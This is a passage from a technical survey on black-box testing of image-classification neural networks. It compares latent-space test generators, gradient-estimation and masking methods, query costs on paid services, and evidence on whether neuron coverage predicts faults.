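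Gradient-based tools calculate pixel values as decimals, and some of the failures they find disappear when the values are rounded to whole numbers. BET avoids this problem. On a VGG16 trained on small photographs, 48.4% of ADAPT's failures disappeared. The paper's figures for ImageNet are less reliable. For all four gradient-based tools on both models, the reported share of failures lost to rounding is identical to the reported share of images with at least one failure, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error.

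Like TensorFuzz, BET can compare a model with its compressed version. Wang and colleagues used TensorFlow Lite to make 8-bit and 16-bit versions of six models, and BET found at least one disagreement for 94% to 100% of the images.

The failure counts make the tests look more informative than they are. On the VGG16 for small photographs, BET found 16,264 failures per image, but those failures had only nine different wrong labels.

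### Generating images in a latent space

BET adds small disturbances to an existing image, while latent-space generators can change its content, for example by opening the top of a handwritten 4. They change the image's position in the latent space and decode the result.

The tools differ mainly in how they choose the change. *SINVAD* (2020) describes a tool that starts with slightly altered copies of an image's code, then mixes and mutates them to make a wrong answer more probable. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry, which generates an image of one class and mixes its code with that of an image from the class the model ranks second most likely. It adjusts the mixture until the two classes have nearly equal probabilities. CIT4DNN, the generator that Dola, McDaniel and colleagues based on Input Distribution Coverage, works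 without guidance from the model and tries only to cover many combinations of latent-space sections, including rare ones.

LATTE, by Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, moves from one image toward examples of other classes:

1. Encode a seed, an image that the model classifies correctly.
2. Choose another class at random, pick an image from it and encode that too. This second code is the anchor.
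3. Divide the straight line from the seed's code to the anchor into ten equal steps and move three steps along it.
4. Replace each part of the new code with the nearest entry in a codebook, a list of 512 entries that the autoencoder learned in training. This keeps the code close to ones that decode into plausible images.
5. Decode the result and query the model.

Suppose one part of the seed's code is (2, 0) and the same part of the anchor's is (7, 10). Moving three tenths of the way from the seed to the anchor gives (3.5, 3). If the two nearest codebook entries are (3, 3) and (5, 3), LATTE uses (3, 3), the closer one.

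Each anchor produces one test, and the model's answers don't affect later tests, so the tester can generate all the images in advance and send them in any order.

Duan and colleagues used ten models, two for each of five datasets: digits, clothing, house numbers, small photographs and ImageNet. They tested six of the models individually, with 100 seeds per dataset and 10,000 tests per seed, and counted a test as a failure when the model's prediction differed from its prediction for the seed.

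| Model | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| LeNet-5 | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 |
| VGG16 | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| ResNet18 | 612 | 4,062 | 4,802 |
| VGG19 | 942 | 5,614 | 6,137 |
| ResNet50 | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |

The paper calls these numbers totals, but like the counts for the saliency-guided tool BayesWarp, they are probably averages per seed. If so, the highest is 63% of 10,000, which is consistent with the error rate of up to about 62% for ARGUS, a similar tool described in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2025). The LeNet-5 result is uncertain either way, because the first paper's text also gives it as over 4,300 with the same settings.

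LATTE found at least one failure for every seed, compared with 98% to 99% of seeds for Mimicry and 29% to 44% for SINVAD. It was also the fastest, taking about 9 seconds per 10,000 tests on small images and just over 50 seconds on ImageNet. Each tool used its own generative model, so part of LATTE's lead may come from a better autoencoder.

These counts are in the same range as those Duan and colleagues report for BayesWarp. LATTE found more failures on three of the six architectures and fewer on the other three. The comparison is only rough, because BayesWarp adjusts brightness while LATTE can redraw an object.

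Duan and colleagues ran pairs of models on 10,000 generated images per dataset and counted how often the two models disagreed. LATTE's images caused 2,756 disagreements on digits, 4,726 on clothing and 4,991 on house numbers. CIT4DNN's caused 718, 2,696 and 2,463 respectively, and SINVAD's caused fewer than 750 on each dataset.

### Why a changed prediction may not be an error

Whether a changed prediction is an error depends on whether the two inputs have the same correct answer. In the small network, moving from (0.1, 0) to (0, 0.1) changes the output from positive to negative. The correct sign changes too, so both answers are right, but the oracle records a failure.

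The oracle can also miss real failures. Moving from (2.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 2.5) changes the correct answer from 1 to -1, but the network's output stays positive. The network's second answer is wrong, but the oracle doesn't record a failure because the prediction didn't change.

This is a serious problem for latent-space tools, which often move an image toward another class on purpose. Weißl and colleagues asked people which classes they recognized in images from Mimicry. On average, 46% of responses to the digits included the original class, and 42% included the class Mimicry was moving the image toward. For ImageNet, only 19% included the original class. Ambiguity is expected because Mimicry looks for borderline images. Also, not every image in the study had changed the model's prediction.

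More direct evidence comes from Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*. Two people looked at 25 generated digits that had changed a classifier's prediction and judged whether each was still a valid example of its original class. Only 11 were. Merabishvili and colleagues then used truncation, which moves an image's code toward the average code:

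new code = average + ψ × (old code - average)

Setting ψ to 1 leaves the code unchanged, while setting it to 0.6 moves the code 40% of the way to the average. At 0.6, 20 of 25 digits were valid, but the valid images were also less varied, so the tester loses some unusual cases. For small photographs, the number of valid images rose from 13 to 17 out of 25.

Duan and colleagues treat a changed prediction as a sign of instability, not as a definite error. They measured how far LATTE's images had moved from their seeds by comparing features from DINOv2, a separate vision model. LATTE's images stayed closer to their seeds than those of SINVAD and Mimicry. But a short distance doesn't guarantee that the correct label is unchanged, since a small change can turn a 4 into a 9.

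BET's oracle is more reliable, because changing each pixel value by at most 13 should rarely alter what a photograph shows. But BET tests only a narrow kind of change.

A tester who compares two models doesn't have to assume that an altered image keeps its label. But as with DeepXplore, the tester needs a second model and misses errors that both models make. The tester also can't tell from a disagreement alone which model is wrong, and an image halfway between a 4 and a 9 may have no right answer. On house numbers, the two models had accuracies of 96.2% and 95.6%, so they could disagree on at most 8.3% of ordinary test images. They disagreed on 49.9% of LATTE's images, so those images must be very different from ordinary ones, either harder or ambiguous.

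A tester can correct for this by having people label a random sample of the reported failures. If they still see the original class in 44% of the sample, as with the first set of digits, about 440 of every 1,000 reported failures are real errors.

### When the service returns only a label

Some of these methods stop working when the service withholds its probabilities.

| Method | What it needs from each answer | With labels only |
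|---|---|---|
| Gini | all class probabilities | cannot rank inputs |
| MaxP | the highest probability | cannot rank inputs |
| DeepGD | all class probabilities | can only select for diversity |
| BET | the target class's probability | cannot tell which changes help until the label changes |
| SINVAD and Mimicry | class probabilities | same problem as BET |
| CIT4DNN | labels from two models | works |
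| LATTE | the label | works |

A tester could estimate uncertainty from labels by querying several altered copies of each image. If the model labels 12 of 20 copies "cat" and 8 "fox", the estimated probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the Gini score is 0.48. This takes 20 queries instead of one, and it measures how sensitive the model is to those particular changes, which may differ from its output confidence.

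Labels are also enough to find where a prediction changes. Merabishvili and colleagues lower ψ step by step and stop at the first value that changes the label. Their schedule has nine values, so each starting image takes at most nine queries. On clothing, they needed 93 starting images to collect 25 cases, and the two assessors judged all 25 valid. On digits, they needed 499 starting images, and the assessors judged 19 of the 25 cases valid.

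Another label-only search uses bisection. The tester mixes a seed with an image that gets a different label, checks the label at the midpoint, and continues with the half in which the label changes. Ten queries locate a change to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images. Merabishvili and colleagues use this kind of search in their other method, although they use the probabilities to choose which classes to mix in.

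### What the queries cost

Most published experiments ran on the researchers' own computers, where an extra query costs almost nothing. A commercial service charges for queries and limits how fast a customer can send them. The table shows how much the published query budgets would cost and how long they would take on such a service, assuming a price of $1 per 1,000 images and a limit of ten queries per second.

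| Method | Published budget | Total queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGD | one query per image in the pool | 10,000 to 26,000 | $10 to $26 | 17 to 43 minutes |
| LATTE | 10,000 for each of 100 seeds | 1 million | $1,000 | 28 hours |
| Mimicry | 15,000 for each of 100 images | 1.5 million | $1,500 | 42 hours |
| BET | 30,000 for each of 5,000 images | 150 million | $150,000 | 174 days |

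DeepGD's cost does not include human labeling of the selected images. LATTE, Mimicry and BET label their failures automatically, but a person still has to check the results.

BET also has to run its queries on an image one at a time, because each change to the image depends on the answer to the previous query. If an answer takes 0.2 seconds, 30,000 queries take 100 minutes per image, and the only way to save time is to work on several images at once.

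Queries alone can find errors in a commercial service. *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution* (2020) reports finding errors in an image service from Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud company, within a limited number of queries.

Testers can also use far smaller budgets than the published ones. LATTE doesn't learn from earlier answers, so its failure rate should be the same for ten tests as for 10,000. At a failure rate of 30%, ten tests per seed would find at least one failure for 97% of seeds if all seeds were equally likely to produce failures. The real share would be lower because seeds vary. Running ten tests on each of 100 seeds would take only 1,000 queries and cost $1 at the assumed price.

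## The case for rebuilding the missing gradients

A tester who lacks gradients can sometimes rebuild or approximate them. Zhou and colleagues studied models inside phone apps and argue that white-box testing only appears impossible for most of them, and that studies that treat these models as closed underestimate how easily they fail. There are four ways to rebuild or approximate gradients, and which ones a tester can use depends on what the model's owner has released.

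| Route | What the tester needs | What the tester gets |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | the model file | every gradient, from a nearly identical model |
| Surrogate model | a similar open model, or many queries to train one | every gradient, from a different model |
| Estimation | numerical outputs | approximate gradients of the outputs |
| Masking | outputs | a map of the parts of the input that mattered |

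### Converting a compiled model

Zhou and colleagues searched 173,905 Android apps from 2021 and 2022 and extracted 244 compiled models. Existing conversion tools turned only 16 of them, or 6.6%, into a version that computes gradients. The researchers' tool, REOM, converted 226, or 92.6%.

Many of the obstacles came from changes that make a model small and fast enough for a phone. One such change is quantization, which often stores each number as one of 256 levels instead of a 32-bit decimal:

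value = scale × (level - zero point)

With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 128, level 178 stands for 0.02 × (178 − 128), or 1. Software that computes gradients generally doesn't accept these whole-number levels, so REOM converts the stored weights back to decimals. It also replaces phone-specific operations with combinations of ordinary ones.

Rounding also turns a smooth curve into a staircase, so the exact gradient of a fully quantized model is zero at almost every input. Zhou and colleagues' replacement formula leaves out the rounding, which restores a usable gradient but slightly changes the function the model computes.

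Conversion usually changed the models only slightly. On random inputs, most converted models' outputs differed from the originals' by less than 0.1% of the output range, though some differed by up to 8%. For nine classifiers with suitable test data, conversion changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point in eight cases and by 1.36 points in the ninth.

The converted model is close enough to the original for generating tests, because the tester can run every promising input on the original file. It is less reliable for measuring neuron coverage, because coverage is sensitive to small differences and replacing operations can change the number of values that count as neurons. A careful tester would take gradients from the converted model and activations from the original.

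Zhou and colleagues then ran gradient-based robustness tests, which look for small changes to an image that alter the model's answer. They compared gradients from the converted model with gradients from a surrogate, and checked the results on the original model. The abstract reports that success rose from 10.23% with the converted model's gradients to 89.03% with the surrogate's. Both figures come from a single ImageNet model, and the changes differed in size. The distance between the original and altered images was 0.01 for the converted model and 1.0 for the surrogate. The next table compares changes of equal size and shows the share of correctly classified images for which the test changed the answer.

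| Task | Converted, size 0.01 | Surrogate, size 0.01 | Converted, size 1.0 | Surrogate, size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 89.0% | 4.6% | 99.7% | 10.2% |
| Plants | 72.3% | 2.6% | 99.9% | 41.4% |
| Cassava disease | 58.0% | 1.3% | 99.9% | 30.9% |
| Birds | 56.0% | 1.3% | 99.5% | 27.7% |
| Insects | 41.8% | 0.6% | 96.3% | 23.9% |
| Fruit | 2.9% | 0% | 99.6% | 4.0% |
| Skin cancer | 1.9% | 0% | 100% | 3.0% |
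| Plant disease | 0.8% | 0% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Sign language | 0.6% | 0% | 100% | 12.4% |

The converted model did better on every task at both sizes, so the advantage is well supported. But the 89% is not typical. At the smaller size, four of the nine models changed their answer on fewer than 3% of the images.

All 18 of REOM's failed conversions involved custom or outdated operations for which it found no equivalent. Developers can create this obstacle on purpose with the obfuscation tool by Zhou and colleagues, which disguises ordinary layers as custom ones. In tests on ten models, it withstood the leading tools for reading model files. Conversion rules also need updating as file formats change, so the success rate on current apps may differ from the one for 2021 and 2022.

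An app's license may forbid extracting or converting its model, and the developer may regard the weights as a trade secret. An outside tester should therefore get permission first. Developers testing their own shipped file don't have this problem.

### Surrogate models

A web service offers no file to convert, but the tester can compute gradients on a surrogate model and try the resulting inputs on the service. For their comparison, Zhou and colleagues searched a public library for trained models whose structure and weights resembled the target's, then trained them further on data for the same task. A customer can't compare weights, but can send inputs to the service, record the answers and train a model to reproduce them. The provider's terms may also forbid this.

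Surrogates are useful for proposing tests. Each proposed test takes one query, and the service's answer shows whether it worked. The last column of the table suggests that the yield can range from 2% to 41%. A surrogate works best when it closely resembles the target. In an extreme case, Odena and Goodfellow used a model's 32-bit version to guide the search for errors in its 16-bit version.

Neuron coverage measured on a surrogate applies only to the surrogate. Suppose a tester queries the small network from the first section only where x1 + x2 is 3 or less. Every answer equals x1 - x2, so a surrogate with only the neurons h1 and h2 reproduces them all. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) cover 100% of the surrogate's neurons but only 2/3 of the real network's, missing the faulty neuron h3.

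More queries wouldn't solve this problem, because outputs alone cannot determine the target's neuron coverage score. Suppose a second surrogate replaces the term 2*h3 with the sum of two identical copies of h3. It matches the real network on every input, but the same two tests cover 2/4 of its neurons instead of 2/3.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

A tester can also estimate gradients from the target's own answers. Let f(x) be one number that the service returns, such as the probability of a class. The tester adds a small step h to input value i and leaves the others unchanged. If f is smooth,

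f(x with h added to value i) = f(x) + h × slope i + an error of order h²

Subtracting f(x) and dividing by h gives

slope i ≈ (f(x with h added to value i) - f(x)) / h

The remaining error is roughly proportional to the step size h. *MAFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of f(x) = x² at x = 2. With h = 0.001, the estimate is 4.001 and the true slope is 4.

This is a one-sided difference, because the step goes in only one direction. The tester needs one query for the original input and one for each input value, so a single gradient for a color photograph with 150,528 values takes 150,529 queries. At the previous section's assumed price of $1 per 1,000 images and limit of ten queries per second, those queries cost about $151 and take more than four hours. A two-sided difference, which steps both ways, is more accurate but takes about twice as many queries.

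The step can also be too small. If the service rounds its probabilities, a tiny change to the input may leave the answer the same, and the estimate is then zero. A bound from Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, leads to the following limit for each input value:

error ≤ L × h / 2 + 2 × ε / h

ε is the largest error in an answer, and L limits how fast the slope can change. The first term grows with the step and the second shrinks, so the best step is 2√(ε/L), which leaves an error of at most 2√(Lε). Suppose L is 1 and the service rounds to two decimal places, so ε is 0.005. The best step is then 0.14, and the error in each slope can also reach 0.14. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a slope of 0.14 means that changing one pixel from black to white would shift the probability by about 14 percentage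 points. Few single pixels have that much influence, so the error could hide nearly the whole gradient. Rounding to six decimal places reduces the maximum error to 0.0014.

Estimation works much better when the input is small. MAFT looks for unfair decisions by models that use tables of personal data. It counts a case as discriminatory if changing only a protected attribute, such as gender, changes the model's decision. It follows the same procedure as EIDIG, an earlier white-box tool, but replaces the real gradients with estimates from one-sided differences. On seven datasets with 8 to 137 attributes, MAFT found 5.6% more discriminatory cases than EIDIG and ran 15.9% more slowly. Neither difference was statistically significant.

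Wang and colleagues compute all the differences in one batch, and they describe the number of runs as independent of the number of attributes. This saves time on the tester's own computer, but a service that charges for each input would still bill for up to 138 inputs per gradient. They did not try the method on images. For services that return only labels, they suggest treating the chosen label as having probability 1. The estimate is then zero unless the step changes the label.

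### Random directions

*AutoZOOM* (2018) rejects the value-by-value method for large images because it takes too many queries. The alternative is to change all the values at once in a random direction, measure the slope in that direction, and average over several directions. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (2019) uses an estimate of this kind to explain closed models:

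gradient ≈ (n / q) × sum over q directions of (slope in the direction × the direction)

Here n is the number of input values, each direction has length 1, and the estimate takes q + 1 queries. At (1, 0), the small network's output has the gradient (1, -1). A tester who tries only the direction (0.6, 0.8) measures a slope of -0.2. The estimate is then 2 × -0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.24, -0.32), a poor match for the true gradient. The direction (0.8, -0.6) gives a slope of 1.4 and the estimate (2.24, -1.68). The average of the two estimates is exactly (1, -1), because the directions are at right angles and their number equals the number of input values.

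The estimate is noisy when it uses fewer directions than there are input values. For the 150,528-value photograph, a short step along an estimate from 1,000 random directions would typically raise the output about 8% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. A single random change of the same length typically has only about 0.3% of the true gradient step's effect.

Using fewer queries for each gradient estimate doesn't greatly reduce the number needed for the whole search, however. According to *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026), the number of steps is proportional to n/s when each estimate uses s random directions at right angles to one another. Each step takes s + 1 queries, so the total is proportional to n + n/s. Going from one direction per step to all n reduces this total by only about half. Berahas and colleagues likewise see no advantage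 in random directions for standard optimization methods. Hikima and Takeda (2025) show in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* that averaging over several directions needs the fewest queries when the answers vary randomly.

These results concern searches for the best value of a function, but a tester can stop at the first failure, which may come early. Random directions also allow the search to begin after a few queries.

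A tester can save more queries by searching over fewer numbers. When only a few input values affect the output, some methods described in *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (2020) need a number of queries that depends mainly on how many such values there are. A tester can also restrict which changes to try. BayesWarp, the saliency-guided tool described earlier, changes the brightness of a 4 by 4 grid, so a one-sided gradient estimate over its 16 cells would take 17 queries, though it would not show the effect of finer changes.

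### Why queries miss hidden neurons

Estimated gradients can replace real ones when the search targets a model's output, but DeepXplore and ADAPT also need gradients of hidden neurons. A prediction service doesn't return those neurons' values, so a tester can't estimate their gradients by measuring how the values change when the input changes slightly.

In the small network, three queries around (1, 0) recover the output's gradient, (1, -1). But as the first section showed, this gradient contains no information about the idle neuron h3, and following it doesn't activate h3.

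With a large step, the tester can detect the effect of a hidden neuron. With h = 3, the tester queries (4, 0) and (1, 3), gets 6 and 0, and estimates the gradient as (1.67, -0.33). Following this estimate far enough activates h3, but the query at (4, 0) had already activated it and returned 6 instead of the correct 4. The tester therefore found the fault by trying a distant input. The estimate doesn't identify h3 or measure its coverage. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2020) similarly explains that queries along random directions estimate the gradient of a smoothed function, which averages f over nearby inputs.

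Differences are more useful when the tester can read a compiled file's activations. Every run returns the values of all the neurons, so the same n + 1 runs give an estimated gradient for each of them. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, the 150,529 runs for a photograph take about 25 minutes. As with exact gradients, the tester has to use the sum before the ReLU. In the small network, the sum for h3 rises from -2 to -1.999 when either input rises by 0.001, which gives the correct gradient, (1, 1). However, compilers often merge the ReLU with the preceding layer, so the sum may not be available.

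### Saliency maps from masked inputs

Some tests use gradients only to find which parts of an input mattered to the network's answer. A tester can find these parts without gradients by hiding parts of the input and observing how the answer changes.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, build a saliency map for an image as follows:

1. Draw a coarse grid, such as 7 by 7, and keep or hide each cell at random with equal probability.
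2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, smooth its edges and shift it by a random amount. This is the mask.
3. Darken the hidden parts of the image, query the model and record the probability of the class.
4. Repeat with thousands of masks. A pixel's importance is the average probability over the masks, weighted by how much of the pixel each mask leaves visible.

LIME and KernelSHAP also switch parts of the input on and off. They then fit a weighted sum that predicts the model's output from the parts that are present, and use the fitted weights as the explanation. As *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021) explains, LIME and SHAP differ in how much each altered input counts in the fit.

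At (2.5, 1.5), the small network has only two inputs to hide. It returns 3 with both present, 2.5 with x1 alone, -1.5 with x2 alone and 0 with neither. The table compares the explanations computed from these four outputs with two that use gradients. The neutral input is (0, 0), and LIME weights the four cases equally.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 2.75 | 0.75 | queries |
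| LIME and KernelSHAP | 3.5 | -0.5 | queries |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.75 | -0.75 | gradients |
| Plain gradient | 3 | 1 | gradients |

All the methods rank x1 first, but they differ on whether x2 raised or lowered the output. The plain gradient measures the effect of a small change near (2.5, 1.5), while LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients measure the effect of moving from zero to that point. Two gradient methods can therefore differ more from each other than from a method that uses only queries.

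For RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for the classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, compared with 1,000 samples for LIME. At the assumed price, a RISE map costs $4 to $8 and takes 7 to 13 minutes. This is much cheaper than a full gradient estimate because the masks come from only 49 cells.

To compare the maps, Petsiuk and colleagues removed pixels from the image in order of importance and tracked the probability of the class. A good map makes the probability fall quickly, which gives a low deletion score. They also added pixels to a blurred image in the same order, where a good map gives a high insertion score. The results for ResNet50 on ImageNet were:

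| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, which uses gradients | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

These scores suggest that a tester loses little by using masks, but they may favor RISE, since the deletion test blacks out pixels as RISE does. They also measure how useful each map is, not how closely two maps overlap. A separate test checked whether the most important pixel lay on the right object. On VGG16, RISE beat the gradient-based and other white-box methods, scoring 87.3% on one dataset, where the best of them scored 80.0%. On ResNet50 it scored 88.9%, close to the best method's 90.6%.

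The sliding window hides one square at a time. With the published settings it needs only about 441 queries, so it may be the better choice when queries are limited.

Masked images can also mislead the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that it may mistake an oval patch on a plain background for a balloon. RISE maps are sometimes noisy too, especially when objects vary in size. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE with 4,000 masks as a control for explanations computed from a model's internals. If those explanations do no better than RISE, access to the internals has brought no benefit.

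### Tests guided by masking

Researchers have already used such explanations to guide tests on text and tables. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) altered 174 film reviews that a classifier had labeled correctly. In each round, it used an explanation to choose an influential word, then replaced that word with a synonym or added a synonym beside it. After 100 rounds, the classifier had failed on 76% of the reviews with LIME, 76% with Integrated Gradients and 56% with SmoothGrad, another gradient method, compared with 32% when words were chosen at random.

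Measured in rounds, LIME therefore guided the search as well as the best gradient method, but the tool computes a new explanation in every round. At 1,000 queries per explanation, 100 rounds would take about 100,000 queries per review, compared with about 100 for the random method. Chen and colleagues judged LIME too slow for generating tests. They used only gradient-based maps for digits and simulated driving.

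Explaining each starting input only once takes less computation. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) presents ExpGA, which uses LIME on tabular data and SHAP on text to find inputs where a protected attribute ranks high in the explanation. ExpGA then mixes and mutates these inputs, using only the model's probabilities. Given an hour on each of six combinations of dataset and protected attribute, it found about four times as many discriminatory cases as ADF, an earlier gradient-based tool.

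Part of that lead came from speed. On one task, ExpGA checked 491,323 candidates and ADF checked 116,119, but the shares that proved discriminatory were closer, at 28.7% and 21.5%. At ten queries per second, checking ExpGA's candidates would take over 13 hours. The explanations also don't fully account for ExpGA's results. When Fan and colleagues kept the same starting inputs but replaced the genetic search with random exploration, the success rate fell to 6% or less.

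Replacing gradients would also be practical for BayesWarp, because it needs only one saliency map per starting image. Making that map with RISE would add 4,000 to 8,000 queries to the 10,000 that the tool already uses on each image, and the whole method could then run on a service that returns probabilities.

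## Do tests that exercise more neurons reveal more faults?

A tester who can only query a network cannot measure the coverage of its hidden neurons. The tester therefore lacks a useful guide if test sets with higher coverage reveal more faults, but otherwise loses little by not having the score. Gradients may still help in other ways.

### Counting faults instead of failures

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether coverage or geometric diversity, their volume-based measure of how varied a set of images is, better predicts faults. They used six combinations of four datasets (digits, clothing, small photographs and house numbers) and five network designs. They counted faults instead of failures because many failures can share one cause.

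They estimated the faults of each model in four steps:

1. Collect every image that the model misclassifies, from both the training and the test data.
2. Run these images through VGG-16, the open image classifier, and record 512 features of each. Add the correct class and the class that the model chose.
3. Compress the resulting 514 numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar images close together.
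4. Group the images with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and leaves out isolated images. Each group counts as one fault.

To check that the groups were meaningful, they retrained two of the models once for each of the ten largest groups, adding 85% of the group's images to the training data and testing on the other 15%. The original models had misclassified all of these images. On average, the retrained models classified 67% and 69% of the held-out images correctly, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. Images in the same group therefore seem to be misclassified for the same reason. A control model retrained without any of these images would show how much of the 28% and 30% comes from retraining alone.

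For the main experiment, Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random samples of ordinary images at each of five sizes: 100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000. They counted the faults in each sample and computed its diversity and coverage scores. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between each score and the number of faults. It is 1 if the samples rank in the same order by score as by fault count, 0 if the two rankings are unrelated, and -1 if they are opposite. With six combinations and five sizes, there were 30 correlations per measure.

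| Measure | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, density version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

They had also planned to include normalized compression distance, the measure based on file compression, but it failed a preliminary check. They built sets of 100 images and raised the number of classes in each set from one to ten. Geometric diversity rose at every step, while the average compression score stayed between 0.9895 and 0.9913. Computing the compression score took about an hour per set.

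### How strong the correlation is

The correlations between geometric diversity and faults ranged from roughly 0.25 to 0.39. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, call any correlation below 0.4 weak. At a correlation of 0.31, the more diverse of two random samples contains more faults about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The results are also more uniform than they should be. With 60 samples, a true correlation of 0.31 would typically produce estimates from about 0.05 to 0.5, and around ten of the 30 results would not be significant. All 30 were. The paper doesn't explain this, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures.

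Coverage may well have a slight positive relationship with faults, but one too weak to guide a tester. With 60 samples, the experiment would miss most correlations weaker than about 0.25, the level needed for significance. Even so, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found 18 significant positive results among the 210 coverage correlations, when chance alone would produce about five. On the 12-layer network for small photographs, the coverage correlations average about 0.09, compared with 0.29 for geometric diversity.

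Random sampling also limits what the experiment can show. Random samples from the same pool resemble one another, so neither coverage nor the number of faults varies much between them. A tester who picks images to raise a score gets a much more unusual set. The later DeepGD experiment compared sets chosen this way, and the black-box method again did better than the best activation-based method, this time by an average of 15 percentage points.

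Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried to include DeepImportance in their comparison. It measures only the neurons that contribute most to decisions, but its code produced errors that its developers did not resolve. They also didn't test NLC, which is based on covariance within layers. Their results are therefore evidence against the older activation-based criteria, but don't show whether the newer ones are useful.

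### The same features on both sides

VGG-16 supplies the features for geometric diversity and nearly all the features for the fault groups. This gives geometric diversity an advantage over coverage criteria, which have no such link to the way the faults were counted. If a sample's misclassified images are far apart in VGG-16's feature space, the diversity score goes up, and the clustering is also more likely to put the images in separate fault groups. Both can happen even if the tested model got all the images wrong for the same reason.

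Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for a related problem, that a varied sample might cover more groups of every kind, including groups of correctly classified images. For two models, they clustered the entire test set and compared how many of these groups each sample covered with how many faults it contained. The correlations ran from -0.27 to 0.17, and none was both positive and significant, so samples that covered more kinds of image did not generally contain more faults. But this check also used VGG-16 features, so it doesn't show whether another network's features would produce the same faults. A direct test would keep VGG-16 for the diversity score and group the failures with features from an unrelated model, such as DINOv2.

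Another result is hard to reconcile with the main finding. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between diversity and the share of misclassified images in preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures. They suspected that repeated failures with the same cause had obscured the correlation. This explanation could hold for large samples, but small ones contain few repeats. Their ResNet20 misclassified about 14% of test images, so a sample of 100 has about 14 failures, and the clustering leaves out about one of these. If the 177 groups were equally large, the remaining 13 failures would fall into 12 or 13 groups. The numbers of faults and failures would then be almost equal, so a score that predicts one should also predict the other. Groups of very unequal size would weaken this argument.

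### Ordinary and adversarial test sets

The early evidence that coverage reflects a test set's ability to reveal errors came largely from adversarial examples. Researchers added them to a test set and saw coverage rise. Chen and colleagues point out that the test set had also doubled in size. When they repeated the experiment with a ResNet-20, 5,000 ordinary photographs gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5%.

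Chen and colleagues therefore compared only test sets of equal size. They used seven coverage criteria and nine combinations of model and dataset, including two ImageNet classifiers, two steering networks and a speech recognizer. For each model and each method of making adversarial examples, they built 500 test sets with random proportions of ordinary and adversarial inputs. They built another 500 from ordinary inputs alone. The study took more than six months of computing.

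The next table shows the correlation between coverage and the share of failures in sets of 1,000 inputs, for two of the seven criteria. The mixed sets contain adversarial images made with FGSM, which changes every pixel by one step in the direction that increases the model's error. The mixed sets for steering contain pictures with parts blocked out, and those for speech contain altered recordings.

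| Model | Density surprise, mixed | Density surprise, ordinary | Strong activation, mixed | Strong activation, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Small photographs, ResNet-20 | 0.71 | -0.05 | 0.73 | -0.03 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | -0.01 | -0.07 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Steering, Dave | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

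Surprise coverage correlates strongly with failures on the mixed sets for digits and steering, but only very weakly on ordinary inputs, so a study that used only those mixed sets would overstate how well it predicts failures. Across all models and criteria, 74% of the 61 correlations on ordinary inputs were not significant, 21% were positive but weak, and 5% were negative. None reached 0.4. Each correlation is based on 500 test sets, enough for even a correlation of 0.09 to be significant, so this is stronger evidence against coverage than the experiment with 60 samples.

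Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results to the small number of errors that models make on ordinary inputs. This explanation fits the digit classifier, which was 98.7% accurate and would make about 13 errors in a set of 1,000, but not VGG-19, which was 64.7% accurate on ImageNet and would make about 353. VGG-19's results may instead be weak because the number of errors varies little from one random set to another. Most random sets of 1,000 would contain between 323 and 383 errors, whereas the share of failures in the mixed sets could range from about a third to nearly all.

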